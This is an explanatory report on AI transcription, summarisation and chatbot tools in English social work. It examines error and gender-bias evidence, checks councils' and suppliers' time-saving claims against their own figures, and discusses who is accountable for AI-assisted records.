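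News reports, including *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026), gave the sample as 39 social workers. But Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, said at the CELCIS webinar that the 39 interviews were mostly with social workers who had used the tools, and the others were with senior managers and with experts from industry and universities. The sample therefore provides little evidence about people who refused the tools, and it is far too small to show how often errors occur. It provides much better evidence of what kinds of error occur and what social workers do about them.

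Most of the social workers were very enthusiastic. Some halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Some said they were working close to a nine-to-five day for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to look at a laptop. One used the time she saved to send children messages beyond the contact the law required, about ordinary things such as how school had gone.

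Even the keenest users had seen errors. In the most serious example, a draft described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts misspelled people's names or included the wrong people. Some mentioned the weather or a family's pets when the social worker wanted the document to cover the parents' intense arguments and the child's distress. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

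The institute concluded that these tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented" in official records, in a passage reproduced in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. The word "new" is fair because, although social workers have always left things out of their notes or phrased them badly, they are unlikely, even when tired, to write down a suicidal thought that nobody expressed.

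The social workers accepted that checking was their job, but they had very different ideas of what it involved. Some skimmed a draft for two minutes, looking for glaring errors, and pasted it into the system. Others went through it line by line and took so long that they saved no time. Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, wrote in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the study, that some spent hours checking and that nobody yet knows how much is enough.

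Bruff said no interviewee admitted to AI errors in their own filed records, though some had seen possible ones in their colleagues' work. It seems more likely that people notice other people's mistakes more easily than their own, and that some interviewees had also filed errors without knowing it, than that the institute happened to interview the careful ones.

Bruff cited academic evidence that transcription can work less well for people with some accents, people whose first language is not English and people with speech impediments. This is a particular problem in social care, because many of the people councils assess have had a stroke or have another condition that affects their speech.

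Most of the council evaluations that Bruff described concentrated on efficiency rather than on how often the tools made mistakes. A few councils with larger digital teams had looked at several measures and involved people with experience of care. Others wanted to do the same but couldn't afford to. Parker said that buyers have no detailed information on how different products compare for accuracy or bias, although 85 councils were using one of them in 2025. Some councils had banned AI transcription in statutory work, while others encouraged it. Some police forces had banned it from their meetings with social workers and children because they doubted its accuracy.

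The institute made four main recommendations. It asked central government to extend its pilots of transcription tools to more councils and to measure more than efficiency. One of these tools is Minute, which officials built and tried out in social care with the Local Government Association. In the longer term, the institute wanted a What Works Centre for public sector AI to gather and share evaluations. It suggested that councils list their transcription tools in the government's public register of algorithms, so that a judge or family could find out where AI might have helped to write a record. It also asked regulators and councils to agree standard guidance on using the tools in statutory work.

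The November guidance came nine months later and may meet part of the last request. The departments' press release does not mention the other three requests.

### Different summaries for men and women

Social workers had noticed false names and invented symptoms, so they could report them to the institute. Parker warned that a slight but persistent gender bias would be much harder to spot, because each summary could look accurate on its own. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), by Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, describes a way to detect such bias. It involves changing the person's gender in real care records, having AI summarise both versions, and comparing the results.

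Rickman took the passages describing each person's needs, written by social workers, from one London council's records of 3,046 older adults between 2010 and 2020. Rickman removed passages shorter than 200 words or longer than 500, near-duplicates, and any that would describe a different situation if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Rickman then used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to tidy the spelling and write a second version of each passage with the gender swapped, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith" and "her flat" to "his flat". Discarding pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length left 617 pairs.

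Four models summarised both versions of every text at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's BART and Google's T5 dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were released in 2024. Rickman's test of fairness was that a summary should not change when only the person's gender changes. The original texts used the same words equally often for men and women, so a consistent difference in the summaries had to come from the model.

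Llama 3 passed. It used 13,696 words about physical health for women and 13,618 for men, a difference small enough to be chance, and it showed no significant difference in any other theme or single word. Gemma did worst of the four. It wrote more about men's health and described their needs more directly:

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
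| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

The difference in words about physical health is only about 5%, but some individual pairs of summaries differ markedly. Gemma wrote that one man had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. For a woman with an identical record, it mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications". It described another man as having a "complex medical history" and his female counterpart as a lady living alone in a town house. Gemma used "despite" more often for women because it tended to describe them as coping despite their conditions. The women's summaries also scored as more positive on two automatic measures of tone, which could put women at a disadvantage because councils allocate care according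 to need.

Rickman also checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men or leaving them out for women. A search for 54 medical terms across all of the almost 30,000 summaries found only 18 cases in which a model had named a condition missing from the original text. The differences between Gemma's summaries for men and women therefore came mainly from omission. However, the original texts were short and tidy, and the search didn't cover invented events or errors in turning speech into text.

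The study has other limits. Nobody made a care decision using the summaries, so Rickman could only argue that a woman whose needs looked milder might wait longer or receive less care. The records could not leave a secure system, so the study used models small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. It does not link Gemma to any product that councils use. Llama 3 also prepared all the texts, which might have helped it, though it is hard to see how this would make it fairer. Other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia articles.

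Llama 3 and Gemma are now more than two years old, so a council should not use these results to choose between them. The results are more useful for showing that two models released in the same year can behave very differently on the same records, and that a newer model is not necessarily fairer, since Gemma's output differed more by gender than that of the 2019 models.

### Searching files, translating and finding gaps

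A search tool first indexes every document it may use. When a social worker types a question, the software retrieves the passages that seem most relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them. Research in Practice reported that North Yorkshire has built one such tool for case records and another, called Policy buddy, for legislation and guidance. The first lets a social worker ask for a child's safety plan in everyday language and receive a summary drawn from case notes, reports and other documents. Indexing everything makes such tools much more expensive to set up and run than ready-made products. Peterborough's Hey Geraldine is also a question-answering tool.

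These tools can hallucinate too, but if the answer links to the documents it came from, a social worker can check it in a minute or so. It is much harder to notice a document that the software failed to retrieve. If a social worker asks whether a child has ever gone missing and the only mention is in a badly scanned police letter, the tool may answer that there is no record of it. A social worker in a hurry could easily take this to mean that the child has never gone missing. An answer could also match its source and still be wrong, because the software retrieved an old safety plan that a later one replaced, or repeated a mistake that someone filed years ago.

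A more basic problem with machine translation is that the person relying on it usually can't read one of the two languages. Research in Practice found that the language support in transcription tools worked best in English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German, and poorly with less common languages, strong accents, technical terms and cultural context. Many families in England speak Polish, Romanian, Panjabi or Urdu, which are not among those five. The research dates from 2024 and the tools have probably improved since, but technical terms and cultural context matter a great deal in social work. For example, an Urdu speaker may call a cousin "brother", and a social worker reading a clear, literal English translation would have no reason to doubt that a brother lives in the house. An interpreter, who can stop and ask what the speaker means, is much safer for a conversation that could affect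 where a child lives.

A tool that identifies gaps in support has to compare, for example, the needs in an assessment with the services in a care plan. Research in Practice described similar quality assurance tools, which compare care plans with set criteria or examples of good practice. Software can do this well when both documents are complete, but a file records only part of someone's life. A tool could report that nobody helps Mr Hall at night, because the draft left out Julie's broken sleep. Or it could find no gap, because the assessment now wrongly shows that he can manage the stairs. The practitioner can dismiss a false warning after a phone call, but nothing prompts them to check when a warning is missing.

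The MHRA, which regulates medical devices, treats this sort of suggestion as more serious than note-taking. In July 2026 it confirmed that tools intended only to transcribe and summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for review are not medical devices (MHRA, 2026). Tools intended to support diagnosis, treatment or prevention are medical devices and must meet safety and performance requirements. Finding gaps in someone's social care is not usually a medical matter, but by the same reasoning it deserves more testing than transcription.

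### What newer models do and do not fix

Parker (2025) wrote in *Transcribing trust* that newer models made speech recognition far more accurate and flexible, which should mean fewer nonsense words and wrong names. Better language models are also likely to invent less and to follow instructions about tone more closely. The tools that the Ada Lovelace Institute studied already used the newer kind of model, so social workers have had some of these gains, but they still found serious errors in the drafts.

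In Canada, Ontario's auditor general also found inaccuracies and hallucinations in AI tools that write doctors' notes, both in testing and in some actual use, according to the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). The auditor found the evaluation of the tools inadequate. A government official disputed how serious the problems were. Doctors' notes differ from social work records, and the finding doesn't establish how often errors occur in either.

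In a very small recent trial, described in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four social workers for two weeks of home visits to older people in South Korea. The social workers found errors in its output, but they also said it included information they had missed during the interviews. A fair test would therefore have to count both the human omissions that AI repairs and the omissions it creates.

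The 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covered 16 studies of gender bias in language models, 15 of which found it. Many of the models in those studies were older than the ones Rickman tested, so the review cannot establish whether current products are biased. Rickman published the code for the gender-swap test, so a supplier or a large council could run it on a current model. They would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the product's underlying model.

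Some of the errors in Mr Hall's case have little to do with the quality of the model. Even a perfect transcript would leave out the wince and the conversation at the door. A model also can't reliably identify which of an hour's remarks matter most to a decision the council has not yet made. Better models could even weaken human review, because a social worker who has found no mistakes for three months will probably start to skim the drafts.

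The AI drafts may also already be better than the notes they replace. Parker accepted that the tools, used responsibly, might match or beat a stretched social worker's own notes. Nobody has properly compared the two in English social care. The University of Oxford is preparing to compare notes written by GPs with notes from AI scribes. A similar study in social work would need recordings of real visits, the social worker's own notes, the AI drafts, and someone with time to check both sets of notes against the recordings.

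## How much time do the tools save, and what happens to it?

The government's main evidence that AI saves time in social care is a 2024 pilot in which 20 people at one council used a transcription tool for four months. Councils and suppliers have since published many other figures for time saved, some much larger. Few include enough detail to check properly, but simple arithmetic shows that several mean less than they seem to.

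### The Swindon pilot

Nineteen social workers and a leadership support officer in Swindon's adult social care department tried the AI tool Magic Notes between April and July 2024, according to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024). Beam, a social enterprise that sells software to councils, makes the tool. The staff used it in 184 meetings, including Care Act and mental capacity assessments. On 1 October 2024 the council announced a 63% cut in administrative time and a new six-month contract with Beam.

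The council evaluated the pilot itself, using baseline time studies and surveys of practitioners, according to *Magic Notes for adult social care*, a case study from Socitm, a membership body for public sector technology staff. It is unclear whether staff logged their hours or estimated them. The difference matters because most of the social workers who kept logs for Lillis and colleagues had misjudged how much they wrote. Beam calls the evaluation "independent" in *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers*, although the council was studying its own pilot.

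Neither the council nor Beam mentions a comparison group of similar staff who carried on without the tool. Without one, the pilot can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes that summer. For instance, staff used two new report templates made for the council, and a better template can save time on its own.

The published figures work out as follows:

| | Before | After | Cut |
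|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up the assessment | 4 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes | 62.5% |
| Assessment conversation, as the government reports it | 1 hour 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Assessment conversation, as the council reported it | 1 hour 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 61% |
| Both together, government figures | 5 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours | 64% |
| Both together, council figures | 5 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes | 62% |

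The headline 63% is probably the write-up figure, rounded up. That fits the council's description of it as a cut in the time social workers spend compiling assessments and logging case notes. If so, the Department of Health and Social Care reported the same result twice in its press release, first as a percentage and then in hours. The figure certainly doesn't cover all of a social worker's administration.

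The pilot was also small. On average, each person used Magic Notes in nine meetings over four months, or about one a fortnight, and not all of these were Care Act assessments. Even if every meeting had saved the full two and a half hours of writing, the total would have been 460 hours, or less than an hour and a half a week for each person. Staff who used the tool for every visit would presumably save more, but Swindon's figures don't show how much.

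### Is a shorter conversation a gain?

The press release presents the shorter assessment conversation as a success, although it leaves the person less time with their social worker. Swindon's cabinet member for adult social care said the tool let staff focus on "meaningful, person-centred conversations", which is hard to reconcile with cutting those conversations from 90 minutes to 35. A reader who commented on Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* asked how the cut could be a benefit.

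The council did not explain it in its announcement. Social workers who don't have to stop and write can get through the same questions faster, so the person might lose nothing. But it's hard to believe that note-taking had filled more than half of each visit.

The drop could also come partly from how the council measured it. Some practitioners dictate to Magic Notes after a visit, and one told researchers about having a "20-minute conversation with myself". If Swindon counted these recordings as assessment conversations, the average would fall without any visit getting shorter. It would also fall if the earlier figure covered the whole visit and the later one only the recorded part.

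If the visits did shrink to 35 minutes, the council should have checked what the shorter visits missed. People often mention the hardest things late, as Julie did at the front door in the example of Mr Hall. A rushed assessment can miss a need that later costs far more than an hour of a social worker's time.

### Staff who find writing difficult

Swindon said the tool particularly helped staff with learning difficulties or visual impairments, and those whose first language is not English. The government repeated the claim about visual impairments and language but left out learning difficulties, for which the council gave its most specific evidence. One dyslexic staff member said the tool stopped their thoughts getting stuck and reduced anxiety. Another, who has learning difficulties, felt "on equal terms" with colleagues. Beam quotes a comment that the tool is good for people working in a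 second language, but neither Beam nor the council quotes anyone who says they have a visual impairment.

The social worker who described talking to Magic Notes for 20 minutes has ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis. According to Community Care, an assessment could take them a couple of days to get right. With the tool, they explained aloud what the person being assessed had said and gave their own views, received a draft two minutes later, and corrected it. They said this at least halved the time.

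These are only a few people's accounts, but they are believable because speaking lets these staff avoid the part of the job they find hardest. They could save much more time than the average for their team. But a dyslexic social worker still has to read the draft closely, and someone working in a second language may find it harder to notice when a fluent sentence has the wrong tone. An employer that provides the tool as a workplace adjustment should probably also allow extra time for review.

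### A chatbot built from one colleague's knowledge

Peterborough's Hey Geraldine does a different job. It is a chatbot based on Geraldine Jinks, a therapy practitioner who had worked for the council for 35 years and was its expert on technology that helps people stay in their own homes. Colleagues kept asking her the same questions, which interrupted her work, and they had nobody to ask when she was on leave. In 2023 the council brought in two firms, Datnexa and Outcome Matters, to help build the chatbot, according to Public Sector Executive's *Council turns long-standing staff member into a Chatbot to support social workers*. The council paid them from a government fund for getting people out of hospital faster.

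Jinks worked with the developers for three months to supply the chatbot's information. Some colleagues thought they were chatting with her in person because she had "written all the answers", she told BBC News in *Council turns experienced worker into AI chatbot*. The chatbot draws on more than 500 pages of information, according to ADASS, the association of directors of adult social services. If a social worker asks about someone who forgets to turn the oven off, it can suggest a locking cooker valve or a visit from the fire service, with links to further help.

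The council rejected off-the-shelf systems because it was worried about data privacy and because the systems did not reflect local circumstances, according to Apolitical's *Hey Geraldine*, which reproduces a government case study. It still built on an existing platform, which Health Tech World's *Council transforms employee expertise into AI chatbot* (2025) identifies as My AskAI.

The government reports over 1,200 questions, with about 15 minutes saved on each, which comes to about 300 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 1,650 hours a year after holidays, so the saving is about 18% of one person's working year, or eight weeks.

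However, the press release leaves out that all this happened in a six-week trial. At that rate, the chatbot would save 2,600 hours a year, the equivalent of more than one and a half full-time staff. But the rate is also a reason to doubt the figure. Staff had about 40 conversations with the chatbot every working day, and at 15 minutes each, Jinks would have needed ten hours a day to answer them, which she can't have been doing before the chatbot existed.

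So staff must have asked it many things that they would otherwise have looked up, asked someone else or not asked at all. Some staff were probably just trying it out. The 15 minutes may also combine the time of the person asking and the person answering. The council hasn't explained how it calculated the figure or reported any check on how often the answers were right. There is still a good case for the tool, because a quick answer on a bank holiday is useful even if it doesn't save anyone 15 minutes.

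### Lancashire's 225,000 hours

Lancashire County Council estimates that its uses of AI "could save at least 225,000 hours a year", according to Microsoft's *Lancashire County Council*. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the number because it sells Copilot, the assistant the council uses. The council has published two other estimates of the hours it expected to free each year: more than 200,000 in *AI tool saves time and puts staff back on the frontline*, and 235,000 in *We're sharing the impact of AI with local authorities across the country*.

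The council called both of its figures "early estimations". But when it announced the higher one, it also said that AI "is saving" more than 200,000 hours a year, which presents a forecast as a result.

The total of 235,000 hours is large mainly because it covers many people. Lancashire has helped more than 6,500 staff, about 68% of its workforce, to use AI tools. The saving is about 36 hours a year for each of them, or about 45 minutes a week. This is quite believable for office staff who write a lot of emails, but the figure isn't specific to social care.

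Lancashire's best example of time saved in social care is the social circumstances report, which describes a person's living situation and the support they have. Social workers used to spend up to two days on each one. They now take three to four hours, because Copilot writes a first draft for them to check and amend.

The typical saving may be much smaller than the ten or more hours a report that this implies. Emma Burt, who leads a mental health social care team at the council, said that the 60 or so reports a month had taken up the equivalent of two full-time social workers. Two people work about 300 hours a month between them, or five hours a report. If Burt's estimate is right, two days was the worst case, and the typical saving is one or two hours. For 60 reports, that would still be a useful 60 to 120 hours a month.

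### Has anyone independent measured it?

The closest to an outside evaluation is a study of Magic Notes that Beam commissioned from Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, which researches data science and AI. They examined usage and feedback from 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden between April and September 2024, and interviewed 11 of them. Social Care Today's *AI is allowing social workers to escape from behind the desk* says they had data about more than 900 recordings. Because the study included Swindon's pilot, its results and the pilot's don't confirm each other.

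The staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5 on average, and several interviewees said it greatly reduced the time they spent writing. They also complained that it processed corrections slowly, so editing could take a long time, and that it worked poorly for team meetings about several different people. The ratings and interviews don't show how long similar staff would have taken without the tool.

Social Care Today then overstated the findings. It reported that social workers at a third of UK councils were spending half as much time on paperwork, although the researchers had studied only three councils. It also reported that social workers across England and Wales could save a quarter of a million hours a year. That would be less than five hours a year for each of the roughly 56,000 council social workers in England alone, and Lancashire by itself expects to save nearly a quarter of a million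 hours.

Beam made a far larger claim when it launched the tool. Pilots in 28 councils had saved social workers an average of more than 12 hours a week, and the company estimated that the tool could save about 7,500 years of time annually across the UK, according to Social Care Today's *'Magic Notes' AI tool saves social workers time on admin*. Even at 1,600 working hours a year, that is 12 million hours, nearly 50 times the later figure. Including the rest of the UK can't explain a gap that large, so at least one of the two estimates is useless for planning.

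Individual councils mostly report that the tools save around half the time staff spend on paperwork. Ealing calculated that Magic Notes reduced the time its adult social care staff spent on administration by 44% to 50%. Kingston's social workers reported saving an average of 50% to 60% of their time on case notes and assessments, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. The Kingston pilot began with three people and grew to just over ten.

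Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* covers children's services, from which the government reported no results. Twenty staff took part. Practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week and business support staff five, and weekly administrative time fell by 46%.

These people are probably right that the tools save time. But they mostly used the same product in small trials and judged the results themselves, and councils that had a disappointing trial have little reason to publicise it. The savings also depend on whom the council is assessing. Kingston found that Magic Notes produced inaccurate transcripts when people had limited speech or the sound was poor, so an average from fluent, straightforward conversations will overstate the saving for a team that works mainly with people who have advanced dementia.

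Minute, the government's own tool, had equally mixed results. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that more than 400 people in 22 councils tested it, and that some said it halved their note-taking. One council reported a reduction of up to 90% for recapping certain meetings. The testers used Minute for procurement boards and leadership briefings as well as social care, so these results are weak evidence of how much time it would save on an assessment in someone's home.

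Minute's successor, Local Transcribe, may provide a better test. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government is working with councils to measure how long staff spend on case notes and how backlogs build up, to see what changes once they have the tool, according to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026). The ministry hopes to have about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year. But it is starting with housing officers and plans to reach other frontline services only during 2027.

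Good evidence is lacking outside social care too. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that claims about AI and public sector productivity often rest on weak evidence, even though a single estimate can drive decisions worth billions of pounds, as Eichler (2026) reported in *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims*. In adult social care, *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, a case study from the public finance accountants' body CIPFA, describes a "significant reduction" in written administration over a 12-week trial but cautions that it is too early to fully understand the effects of such projects.

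### What the savings leave out

Licence costs are the easiest to find. Lambeth approved a two-year, £96,000 contract with Beam for Magic Notes in June 2025, according to Open Council Network's *Proposal for direct award of contract with Beam for the Magic Notes* (2025). Herefordshire agreed in December 2025 to pay Beam £75,000 for one year, according to Open Council Network's *RoOD* (2025).

These are fairly small sums for a council. If an hour of a social worker's time costs about £30, Herefordshire would need to save 2,500 hours a year to cover its contract. Fifty social workers could do that by saving about an hour a week each. So the licence could pay for itself even if the true saving is a small fraction of what suppliers claim, provided the council can put the hours to use.

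Minute costs about 50p a meeting to run, and less than £3 a month for each user, but this covers only the technology. The councils that tested it also spent a lot of staff time on training, support and approval, and 41% of them took more than a month to complete internal checks. Kingston's training for Magic Notes included role-play, and Beam offered to shadow staff. Kingston included the tool's price when it calculated the net benefit for each supervision meeting, where write-up time fell from 40 minutes to less than ten. Swindon and Lancashire don't mention such a calculation in their announcements.

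Review time is harder to measure. Swindon's hour and a half for a write-up presumably includes checking and correcting, since the software drafts the text in minutes, but the council doesn't say so. When social workers estimate how many hours a week they have saved, they may or may not subtract the time they spent on corrections. Parker argued that any calculation of costs and benefits has to include this work, and that employers should protect some of the saved time for it.

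A worse problem with counting only hours is that it rewards careless checking. A social worker who skims every draft will report a larger saving than one who checks it properly, and someone else will later bear the consequences of a missed error.

Measuring quality would help catch this, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluations favour efficiency, and the published results are consistent with that. Beam says the Swindon pilot led to better assessments that reflected people's own voices more accurately, but gives no measure of either. It also reports that 100% of staff wanted to keep the tool, but this measures whether they liked it, not whether their assessments improved. Kingston reported transcripts that were more than 96% accurate, though an accurate transcript can still lead to a poor summary. None of these councils reported asking the people they had assessed whether the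 help they received had improved.

### Where the saved time goes

Some of the time saved may only replace unpaid overtime. Social workers in Dumfries and Galloway were working an average of 44.65 hours a week on 36-hour contracts, and an AI transcription tool now saves them about nine hours a week, according to *AI tool helping social workers in Dumfries and Galloway manage workloads* (McLean, 2026). If both figures are right, the saving is almost exactly the overtime, so staff could use all of it to go home on time and families would see no more of them than before. That would still be a benefit, and it might help the council keep its staff, but it is not the benefit ministers have promised.

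Most of the social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed could decide for themselves how to use the time they saved. Parker reported that a team leader warned this might change if services brought in larger caseloads or quicker appointments.

More contact and more cases are not always easy to separate. One practitioner in the Turing study said the tool left time to "see more people more frequently", which includes both. Procter named the number of people social workers can support as one of the tool's benefits. Supporting more people helps those on a waiting list, but people who already have a social worker may have to share that worker with more people.

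Few councils seem to have checked what staff do with the time they save. Kingston and Beam set up a way for staff to record how much time they save and what they do with it, but the published case study doesn't include the results. Kingston also says it turned some of the saved time into money for services that aim to prevent people from needing more care.

Small time savings are hard to turn into money. If 20 staff each save 15 minutes, the total is five hours, but none of them has time for an extra visit, and the council's wage bill stays the same. To save money, the council has to leave posts empty, use fewer agency staff or cut jobs.

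Worcestershire County Council is consulting on cutting the equivalent of 22 full-time roles in children's and adults' social care and using AI for the administrative work. Eichler (2026) reported this in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, three days before the government published its guidance. The council, which faces a £98 million budget gap next year, says Beam's tool could free 20% to 30% of social workers' time. It says it aims to transform services rather than remove staff, while the union Unison says the roles are "critical to safeguarding".

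## Who answers for a record or report that AI helped to write?

A council that cuts posts because software has taken over the paperwork, as Worcestershire proposes to do, still has to answer for errors in that paperwork. Suppose the "t" did drop out of Mr Hall's "can't", his social worker missed it, and his support plan therefore gave him no help on the stairs. A month later he falls. The social worker filed the assessment, the council bought the tool and relied on the draft, and the supplier's software got the word wrong. All three answer to different people for different things, and the supplier probably doesn't answer to Mr Hall.

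### The social worker, the council and the supplier

The social worker answers to her regulator, Social Work England. Anyone can raise a concern about a registered social worker, and in the most serious cases the regulator can strike the person off. It considers whether she is fit to practise, so it won't get Mr Hall a new assessment or any money. One missed letter is very unlikely to end her career, though a habit of filing drafts without reading them might.

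The council answers to Mr Hall. The Care Act places the duty to assess him on the council, not on the employee who visits, and the council keeps that duty when it buys software. If he complains and isn't satisfied with the council's reply, he can go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates councils rather than individual social workers. In a child's case, the council also answers to the family court, because the council applies for the care order and has to prove the facts behind it.

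The supplier answers to the council under their contract. Mr Hall is not a party to that contract, so he usually couldn't enforce it, and he can't sue the software because nobody can. Lawyers are still working out how existing law applies. *Lawyers using AI* (Pratt, 2026) discusses a draft statement on liability for AI harms from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law treats new technology.

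Even the council might recover little, because software contracts commonly cap what the supplier has to pay, often based on the fee, and Herefordshire's fee for a year of Magic Notes is £75,000. The contract is probably more useful for setting terms in advance, and a council could require the supplier to report error rates, to give warning before changing the underlying language model, and to keep recordings for as long as the council needs them.

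Lawyers who use AI are in much the same position as social workers. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, concluded in October that lawyers who use AI do not pass their responsibility for a document to the technology provider, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*.

### What the regulator expects of social workers

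Social Work England's professional standards date from 2019, before councils had tools like these, but several fit AI-assisted work fairly well. Social workers must keep clear, accurate and up-to-date records that show how they reached their decisions, and a case note with an invented symptom is inaccurate whether a person or a program wrote it. They must also handle people's information lawfully, must not falsify records, and must be clear about who is accountable for any work they delegate.

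The duty to show how they reached a decision is harder to apply. If a language model chose which of Mr Hall's remarks to include and arranged them under headings, the assessment may present a tidy line of reasoning that his social worker never followed. It would then be a poor account of how she reached her decision, even if every fact in it were right.

Social Work England, the regulator, reported in its 2025 research that where employers had introduced AI, it was not always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software's maker answered for the results. For the research, the Open University reviewed 119 articles and 44 less formal publications, and Research in Practice ran a survey, interviews and focus groups with social workers, employers, educators and people with experience of social work. A range of respondents thought that social workers should be responsible for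 the accuracy of their own records. The research also identified a large role for employers, including buying tools responsibly, training staff, checking the quality of the tools' output and supervising their use.

Of the 155 social workers who completed the survey, 40% had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without being directed to. Those acting on their own are the most exposed, because their council is unlikely to have tested a tool it doesn't know about, and they would find it difficult to argue later that the council should share the blame. The sample is small, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession.

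Among the social workers in the survey who had graduated in the past five years, 86% said their course had included no specific preparation for using AI in practice. The regulator may therefore be holding people responsible for skills their courses did not cover.

Research in Practice recommended that Social Work England consider updating its standards and guidance to reflect the use of AI. The regulator endorsed the recommendation and said it would decide how to respond. It was still discussing the issue in May 2026, when it held a roundtable at the Birmingham summit with regulators from the other UK nations, principal social workers, academics, BASW and people with experience of social work.

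Those present wanted any regulation to make explicit that AI should play no role in decisions about someone's care. That would rule out a type of tool the government promotes, which finds gaps in a person's support, because it plays some role in deciding what to provide even if a practitioner makes the final decision.

Social Work England reported that people disagreed about how detailed any guidance should be. Some hoped the regulator could anticipate problems and stop them becoming fitness-to-practise cases. Others worried that prescriptive guidance would soon be out of date, or would contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI. They preferred a few lasting principles.

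Detailed guidance seems unlikely to weaken accountability, because social workers already follow detailed rules on child protection enquiries and still answer for how they carry them out. Guidance that names products would date quickly, but it can classify uses of AI instead. The Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, did this in January 2026, and a family judge applied its categories that September.

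### Who should do the checking?

Human review leaves the final check to the practitioner, who typically did not choose the tool, cannot see how it works and has perhaps 15 other cases. CASCAIDr objected that having a "human in the loop" is itself work, which takes up scarce capacity and varies in quality. Overloaded social workers will be tempted to trust the draft or skim it. A council could then buy a tool, count the hours it saved, and blame the social worker for an error she would have caught if she had spent those hours checking.

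The usual answer is that professional judgement cannot be delegated. The reason is practical as well as principled. Mr Hall's social worker was in the kitchen and saw him wince, which nobody in the council's IT team saw. If she could blame the tool for what she filed, no one who had met Mr Hall would be vouching for his assessment.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different failures. Only the practitioner can say whether the draft accurately describes the visit. But the council decides how many cases she has, whether she gets time to check, which tool she uses and whether she can replay the recording. She is at fault if she skims a draft when she had time to check it. But if a whole team of 20 skims because the council raised caseloads in expectation of the promised savings, it is hard to see that as 20 separate lapses of professional judgement. At the launch of the November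 guidance, Isabelle Trowler likewise said that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI.

### What an effective check requires

There is little direct evidence on how many errors social workers miss. The Open University's review noted a lack of empirical research on AI in social work generally. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) describes a study in which 27 social service practitioners helped to design a generative AI tool and another 24 tested it and discussed it in focus groups. That design can show how practitioners use such a tool and what they think of it, but measuring how many errors they miss would require giving them drafts containing known errors.

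Psychologists have found that pilots and doctors tend to check an automated system less carefully when it is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. The social workers who told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they skimmed drafts for two minutes behaved similarly.

Even careful social workers will miss some errors if they check enough drafts. Suppose that one draft in 20 contains a serious error and that social workers catch four out of five of these. Both rates are invented, and social workers may catch fewer. The foster family that Lillis and colleagues followed had 145 case notes in eleven months. At these rates, the drafts of those notes would contain about seven serious errors, and one or two would remain after checking. Since social workers use case notes to write everything else, even one or two errors could mislead a court.

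A social worker needs to check an AI draft within a day or so, while she can still remember the visit. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) pointed out that a social worker who gives evidence months after a meeting may not recognise the AI version of it, particularly if she didn't review the draft at the time. She also needs to check the draft against something else, and her own brief notes will do for most purposes. It would help to write down the few facts that matter before opening the draft, because a reader who starts with a fluent summary is unlikely to think of what it leaves out.

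She also has to check whether AI has shaped the substance of the record, as well as looking for mistakes. The Society for Computers & Law gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. Although the employee supplied the facts, the assistant might choose which events to emphasise, strengthen the language about causes or add inferences. Proofreading for obvious errors would not settle whether it had done so. The equivalent in Mr Hall's case is "refuses personal care", which contains no factual error that a quick reader would notice.

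A social worker can do all this herself if she has the time, but she can't tell how her error rate compares with her colleagues' or whether the tool got worse after an update. The council could find out by having someone compare a sample of filed notes with the recordings every month, or by occasionally planting an error in a training draft. The cost of either would reduce the savings that councils report. But without some check like these, a council that relies on human review doesn't know whether the review works.

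### Cornwall Council v M and F

The independent social worker who left Copilot's comments in her expert reports gave evidence in *Cornwall Council v M and F* [2026] EWFC 306, which a family judge heard in September 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it appears to be the first case in which an English court considered in detail how an expert witness used AI.

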